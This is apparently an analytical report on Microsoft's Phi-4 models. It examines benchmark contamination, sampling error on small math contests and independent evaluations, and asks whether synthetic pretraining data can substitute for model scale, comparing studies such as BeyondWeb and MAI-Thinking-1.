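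Rephrasing is a particular concern for Phi-4 because much of its training data is rewritten text, including new versions of questions that people had written. If a test question was among the originals, the rewriting could have disguised it. Searching the originals for test questions before rewriting them would prevent much of this. Abdin and colleagues say they decontaminated all the questions and solutions they collected, but not whether they did so before the rewriting. Even a search of every original would miss a test question that the generating model had memorized in its own training and reworded.

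The list of benchmarks also omits AIME and OmniMath. The team added AIME 2024 and OmniMath when it checked the fine-tuning data for Phi-4-reasoning, but that model started with whatever Phi-4 had learned in pretraining. For these two tests, the published lists therefore cover only fine-tuning, the later and much smaller part of the training.

### Were the new contests really new?

A contest held after the training data was complete avoids most of these problems. The AMC questions appeared on or after 6 November 2024. By then, the team had collected all of Phi-4's data and the other companies had released the models in the comparison.

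When the team chose the final version of Phi-4 from three candidates, it already knew the AMC scores of the two it rejected. It measured the chosen model's score afterwards and says it chose on other grounds. All three averaged more than 89 points, so the choice can't have raised the score by much. But it could have affected the ranking, because a candidate just above 89 would have finished behind Gemini, which scored 89.8.

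Abdin and colleagues argue that the AMC result shows leaked test questions did not inflate the MATH score. The result does make it unlikely that Phi-4 had mostly memorised MATH, since a model relying on memory would have done badly on new problems. But Phi-4 could be good at mathematics and still have seen some of the test questions, so leaks may have added a few points to its 80.4%.

The fresh test for Phi-4-reasoning was AIME 2025. Abdin and colleagues call it "contamination free" because the contest took place after they had finalised the data. They don't say when they finalised it, so outsiders have to trust that the contest came later.

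A new contest can also contain problems similar to ones already online. In February 2025 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who later co-wrote the Phi-4-reasoning report, used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to look for earlier versions of the AIME 2025 problems. He found the first problem on the question-and-answer site Quora and near-identical versions of others elsewhere. Balunovic and colleagues did a fuller search with the same tool and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems online, but of only one HMMT problem. They judged that most of these problems were easy and that the overlap didn't affect the overall results.

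A rough calculation supports the mathematics results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Its score of 78.0% equals 23.4 of 30 problems. Even if it solved all eight suspect problems, it still solved 15.4 of the other 22, or 70%. On HMMT, where the search found almost nothing, Phi-4-reasoning-plus again finished behind o3-mini-high and ahead of o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

The AIME 2024 results deserve less trust. Microsoft used that exam to compare fine-tuning recipes and to choose when to stop the reinforcement learning, so the score is probably a little too high. Balunovic and colleagues also found signs that many models had trained on its problems. To account for differences in difficulty, they compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams with those of equally ranked human contestants. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview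 scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT.

The team used AIME 2024 to pick the final version of Phi-4-reasoning-plus, but the gain from reinforcement learning doesn't seem to depend on that. The model beat Phi-4-reasoning by 6.7 points on AIME 2024, and by more on two tests the team didn't use to pick it, AIME 2025 (14.9 points) and HMMT (9.8 points).

### How much can 30 questions show?

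A score on AIME 2025 has two sources of error. The model's answers vary from run to run, so its score does too. The contest also has only 30 problems, and the model might have done better or worse on another 30 of the same kind.

Abdin and colleagues measured how much scores varied between runs. Over 50 runs, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B scored between 30% and 70% on single runs, and o3-mini between 70% and 100%. The scores of Phi-4-reasoning-plus mostly overlapped with o3-mini's and barely overlapped with the distilled model's. Even two five-run averages for the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points. Abdin and colleagues conclude that comparisons based on a single run can easily mislead.

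Averaging 50 runs makes this error much smaller. The standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, so the standard error of its average is 4.6 ÷ √50, or about 0.7 points.

More runs do nothing about the choice of problems. For a score of 78% on 30 problems, the standard error from that source can be as large as

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 points.

This maximum applies to a model that solves each problem either every time or never. Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved some problems in only some runs, so its score varied between runs. Removing that variation leaves √(7.6² − 4.6²), or about 6 points.

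Phi-4-reasoning-plus led DeepSeek-R1 by 7.6 points on AIME 2025, or a little over two problems. Because both models were tested on the same problems, part of the error cancels out in the comparison, but calculating how much would require their results on each problem. The lead alone is weak evidence that Phi-4-reasoning-plus was better, though a 12-point lead on HMMT strengthens the case. Its AIME lead over the distilled 70B model was 26.5 points, or about eight problems, which is much harder to explain by chance.

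The AMC comparison has the same weakness. The Phi-4 report gives 100 runs in one place and ten answers per question in another, but either number is enough to make the run-to-run error small. The four test papers contain only 78 different questions, some of which appear on two papers. At Phi-4's score, the choice of questions could add a standard error of up to about 9 points out of 150, several times its 2-point lead over Gemini.

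OmniMath has more than 4,000 problems, so the standard error from the choice of questions is only about 0.6 points. But the problems come from older competitions and have been online for longer.

### Independent tests

Microsoft produced all the Phi scores above. MathArena is an outside benchmark designed to test models on new competitions before the problems can enter anyone's training data. Balunovic and colleagues collect each competition's problems when they are released, run every model four times and average the results. A program checks the final answers, a language model checks them again, and a person reviews any disagreement. For competitions that require proofs, two human judges mark each solution independently.

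They tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Their main table covers only the strongest recent models and doesn't list a Phi model, but it includes scores for the top 1% of human contestants, who got 84.4% on AIME 2025 and 66.8% on HMMT. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored somewhat lower on both in Microsoft's runs, at 78.0% and 53.6%.

Another kind of test rewrites familiar problems to see whether a model still solves them. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) does this with problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Some versions change only the surface of a problem, while "kernel" versions change its mathematical core. On a sample of 100 problems, surface changes lowered the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, by at most 11.8 points, while kernel changes lowered it by 23.7 points. Of the 76 problems with valid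 results in both forms, the model solved 24 only in the original form and 6 only in the kernel form.

A drop like this could mean the model had memorised the originals, or that the new versions were harder. The same uncertainty affects tests that compare old and new problems. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025) sorted problems from an online forum by date and found that models did significantly worse on the newer ones. They suggest the models had seen some of the older problems in pretraining. Abdin and colleagues found a similar decline when they ran the Phi models and others on AIME papers from 1983 to 2025, but the contest may also have become harder.

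### Later 14B models

Newer models of the same size have since overtaken Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The French company Mistral AI made its 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 by cutting down a 24-billion-parameter model and training the smaller one to match the larger one's predictions. Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, report scores for its reasoning version and for Alibaba's Qwen 3 at the same size:

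| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3 | 78.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 83.7 | 73.7 | 55.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 89.8 | 85.0 | 67.5 |

The Phi scores come from Microsoft's tests and the other two from Mistral's, so small differences mean little. Mistral labels its figures "pass@16", which usually means the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, an easier standard than Microsoft's. But Liu and colleagues say they used pass@16 to reduce variance, which better fits an average over 16 runs.

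Mistral also trained Ministral 3 to write answers of up to 80,000 tokens, compared with about 32,000 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The AIME 2025 problems had been online for months by the time Mistral published these results, so contamination could account for part of Ministral 3's lead.

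## Can synthetic data replace scale?

Synthetic data seems to have replaced some scale in Phi-4, which matches models several times its size on mathematics and science tests. However, it stores far fewer facts than those models, and its training compute figures exclude the compute used to generate its synthetic data.

### Four kinds of scale

Scale can mean the number of parameters in a model, the number of tokens it is trained on, or the computation used to train it, which depends on both. With synthetic data, the training of the models that generated the text also matters.

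A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, took an estimated 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6.3 × 10²⁴, or 7.5 times as many. But Phi-4 used about twice as much computation as phi-3-medium, its predecessor of the same size.

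The formula doesn't include the compute used to write the data. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates this as 4 × the writing model's parameters × the tokens it writes, with half for processing the source text and half for generating a version of the same length. Phi-4's two main synthetic categories contain 580 billion unique tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model would have needed about 1.6 × 10²³ operations to write them, a fifth of the compute used to train Phi-4. Critiques, extra drafts and discarded answers would add to this. Repetition reduced the compute needed, because the team could generate a text once and train on it many times.

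The formula also leaves out the training of GPT-4o and the other models that wrote or judged the data. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o anyway, so making Phi-4 didn't add to that training, but the method only works if someone has already trained a capable model.

### Where larger models still lead

In the Phi-4 report, Abdin and colleagues compare it with much larger models:

| Test | Phi-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
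|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 49.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 84.8 | 86.3 | 88.1 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's own questions) | 56.2 | 57.1 | 72.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 89.3 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0 | 20.9 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 does best on mathematics and science, although strict formatting rules may have lowered Llama's MATH score. Phi-4's low IFEval score may have little to do with its size. Abdin and colleagues attribute it partly to synthetic data that focused on questions and reasoning, and they expect that training on data for following instructions would raise it.

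SimpleQA is harder to interpret because its score can fall when a model admits that it doesn't know. If c is the share of all questions a model answers correctly and t is the share it attempts, the score is

2c ÷ (1 + t).

Microsoft ran Phi-4 several times on trivia questions, then trained it to answer those it usually got right and decline those it usually got wrong. This kind of training can greatly reduce a model's wrong answers while slightly lowering its score on SimpleQA. A model that attempts every question and gets 6% right scores 6. If it attempts only 6% of the questions and gets half of those right, it scores 5.7, but its wrong answers fall from 94% of all questions to 3%. Before this training, Phi-4 scored higher on SimpleQA than Qwen 2.5 14B, which scored 5.4.

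Refusals can't explain most of the gap to the larger models. By the formula, a score of 3.0 means Phi-4 answered at most 3% of the questions correctly, however many it declined, while Llama must have answered at least 11% correctly and GPT-4o at least 24%. Abdin and colleagues estimate that small models like Phi-4 can answer only 5 to 10% of these questions correctly.

### What happened when Microsoft removed the web pages

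Phi-4's training data probably contributed to this weakness too. While designing the mixture, the team took partly trained models of several sizes and continued training them on two mixtures with the same total number of tokens. Models that trained on a set of synthetic data 12 times scored higher on MMLU than models that trained on it 4 times and on more new web pages. All of them had already trained mostly on web text, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without web text.

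Abdin and colleagues tested that more directly with two 13-billion-parameter models trained on no original web pages. Each went through its data more than 20 times. Their scores, relative to phi-3-medium's, included:

| Training data | MATH | HumanEval (code) | MMLU | TriviaQA (facts) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic data without web rewrites | +4.9 | +12.1 | +0.8 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic data, half web rewrites | +8.1 | +13.3 | +0.3 | −7.7 |

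Neither model did worse than phi-3-medium on any of the other four tests. The gains don't show that removing web pages helped, because these models also had newer synthetic data. The loss on TriviaQA is more informative, since it occurred despite the newer data. Adding web rewrites roughly halved that loss, probably because a reworded page keeps incidental facts that an exercise based on the page would drop. The team also found that models trained only on synthetic data made up more facts.

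The team chose Phi-4's final data mixture by training 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. A mixture with more synthetic data averaged 0.8 points higher than the chosen one, scoring 4.0 points higher on MATH but 3.0 lower on TriviaQA. Another, which combined synthetic data with more web pages, scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA and had the same average as the chosen mixture. Microsoft therefore gave up a little reasoning performance to keep more factual knowledge, although the team reports that later training mostly closed the gap with the synthetic-heavy mixtures.

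Human-written data was also valuable for reasoning. The team favoured human-written questions over synthetic ones and found that rewritten versions of human questions helped less than the originals. They don't publish the scores for either comparison.

### Did Phi-4 surpass its teacher?

Abdin and colleagues argue that their methods "go beyond distillation" because Phi-4 beats GPT-4o, which they call its teacher, on GPQA and MATH. The GPQA lead is 5.5 points, or 11 of 198 questions. GPT-4o scored higher on the other 11 tests in the report's main comparison. GPT-4o's 16-point lead on PhiBench is especially relevant because the team wrote those questions and made sure they weren't in Phi-4's pretraining data.

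A student model can also beat its teacher on a test after learning only from the teacher's own answers. Suppose the teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If it answers five times, the most common answer is right 68% of the time. A student trained on these majority answers could beat the teacher's single attempts. Microsoft used majority voting widely in Phi-4's data.

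Phi-4's training also used information that didn't come from GPT-4o. Microsoft included human-written problems, books and papers, and ran synthetic code against tests to remove mistakes left by the model that generated it.

After supervised fine-tuning, Phi-4 was still 3.3 points behind GPT-4o on GPQA, so its eventual lead there came from preference training. It was already 2.5 points ahead on MATH at that stage, so that 2.5-point lead must have come from the earlier training.

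The team could have separated some of these effects by training one model on single, unchecked answers and another on majority or checked answers, but they report no such experiment. Phi-4's scores suggest that it learned to do more than copy GPT-4o's typical answers, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from synthetic data.

Roberts and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that rewriting can help without a stronger teacher. They pretrained models on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens of web text, then used those models to rewrite the same text. The rewrites could therefore add little outside knowledge. They then trained new models of the same size on mixtures of the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new models predicted unseen text better than the best models trained on the originals alone.

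### Controlled comparisons

Phi-4 differs from competing models in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of its data. Other researchers have trained models that differ only in their training data.

DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from a company that sells data curation. It compares the company's rewritten web pages with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection, and with two public synthetic datasets. The synthetic datasets made up 40% of their mixtures, and the rest was RedPajama. The models below trained on 180 billion tokens each, and the scores are averages over 14 tests:

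| Training data | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| RedPajama only | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With Cosmopedia (textbooks, posts and stories) | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With Nemotron-Synth (Nvidia's rewritten pages) | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| BeyondWeb | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Here better data raised scores more than extra parameters did. Moving from 3 to 8 billion parameters added 2 to 3 points, while replacing RedPajama with BeyondWeb added about 7. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, 7.7 times fewer, and the Nemotron-Synth model's after 66.2 billion, 2.7 times fewer. These savings don't account for the compute used to generate the data.

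Some of BeyondWeb's advantage may come from the pages it rewrites, which the company had selected for quality. In a smaller test that began with selected pages, the score was 45.6 after adding ordinary web pages, 49.2 after adding simple rewrites of the selected pages, and 50.4 with BeyondWeb.

DatologyAI also tested whether synthetic data can make up for a shortage of web text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens of unrepeated web text scored 46.2. Training twice on half of that text gave 45.5, and replacing the second pass with continuations written by Llama 3.1 8B brought the score back to 46.2. BeyondWeb again reached 50.4. But as the company acknowledges, Llama had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge from that training, so Llama's larger training set partly explains why the smaller model needed less web text.

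Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Meta, were more cautious in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rephrase web pages and write new textbooks, then varied the proportion of synthetic text.

Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web pages, at larger data budgets. Rephrased text alone was no better than web pages, and textbooks alone were notably worse. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs but rose with scale.

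A larger writing model didn't necessarily help. In another set of trials, Llama 3 8B wrote better training text than the 3B version, but the 70B version did no better than the 8B and was sometimes worse. DatologyAI similarly found little benefit from writing models above 3 billion parameters. A very large model may therefore be unnecessary for simple rewording, but neither result shows how large a model Microsoft needed to write difficult mathematics exercises.

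Phi-4's pretraining data was at least 55% synthetic, well above the 30% that Kang and colleagues recommend for rephrased text. The two figures are compatible because Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary English and left out mathematics and code, which Phi-4's data emphasised.

Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of synthetic data depends heavily on the subject. They used rewrites from FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token collection introduced in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), and counted the computation needed to generate them. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% in small runs to 32% at 10²² operations. For mathematics and code, it reached 100%. Their web text was weak in both subjects, but the rewriting model, SmolLM2-1.7B, had trained on specialised collections, so its rewrites probably added some of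 that material. Phi-4 had its own code and academic sources, so 100% is unlikely to be the right share for it.

The model with 32% rewrites also outperformed SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 kinds of text, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training computation. It was slightly worse on average, needing 0.983 bits to predict each byte of text compared with SmolLM2's 0.972. It also had 22 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as SmolLM2, so this doesn't show that a small model can outperform a larger teacher.

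The largest runs in all three studies used about 1% of Phi-4's training computation. The studies show that synthetic data can reduce the training needed at that scale, but they don't establish that the same savings or proportions hold for a model like Phi-4.

### A Microsoft model without synthetic pretraining

In June 2026 another part of Microsoft took nearly the opposite approach. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens with no text generated by language models. The team tried to remove AI-written pages from its web data. When it used language models to clean documents, it let them delete text but not add any. It also ruled out distillation from other companies' models.

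Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* gives two main reasons. The company wants abilities to be "learned, not inherited", because it believes that a model that imitates another is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. It also wants to trace what shaped its own model, which is difficult with Phi-4 because Microsoft hasn't named the models that wrote Phi-4's pretraining data. The claim about adaptability is plausible, but the newsletter writer kenhuangus points out that the technical report mostly asserts this benefit rather than measuring it.

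MAI-Thinking-1 learned from Microsoft's own models. The company trained specialised versions and distilled them into a single model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. Instead of using another company's reasoning traces, Microsoft relied on thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 90 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

MAI-Thinking-1 scored 94.5% on AIME 2026 and 97.0% on AIME 2025, where Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 78.0%. Strong mathematical reasoning therefore doesn't require synthetic pretraining data. But MAI-Thinking-1 has about 1 trillion parameters and uses about 35 billion of them for each token. By the same formula, counting only the parameters in use, its pretraining took about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7.4 times Phi-4's. It also came out more than a year later and had far more reinforcement learning, so this is not a controlled comparison.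 Synthetic data could still be a useful substitute for scale in a smaller model.

The two teams also disagree about how often to repeat data. In its search for a pretraining mixture, Microsoft AI allowed at most 8 passes through any dataset to avoid overfitting and diminishing returns, while Phi-4 was trained on nearly 14 passes through its main synthetic data. Both choices may be reasonable, since Microsoft AI argues that larger models memorise repeated text more easily, and its model has about 70 times as many total parameters as Phi-4.

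Microsoft AI also found that small trials can lead developers to choose the wrong data. It compared a mixture rich in science and technology with one that was about half code. On a science and technology test, the science-rich mixture did better with models using 5 billion parameters per token. With models using 23 billion, it fell behind partway through a run of about 20 trillion tokens. The team suspects the cause was two high-quality but repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-rich mixture and only 0.3% of the other. After the team changed its selection method, the mixture that did best in small trials also did best in a larger check.

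Abdin and colleagues report that clearly different data mixtures ranked in much the same order at 7 and 14 billion parameters, so they ran their trials for Phi-4 at the smaller size. The length of the trials may have been a bigger risk, since they used 1 trillion tokens and Phi-4 trained on about 10 trillion. With 40% synthetic data, a trial would go through the 290 billion unique synthetic tokens only 1.4 times, unless the team used a smaller sample to imitate Phi-4's repetition. Microsoft AI did reduce its datasets for this purpose, but Abdin and colleagues don't say whether they did. It is somewhat reassuring that the scores of their 13-billion-parameter models kept improving through more than 20 passes.
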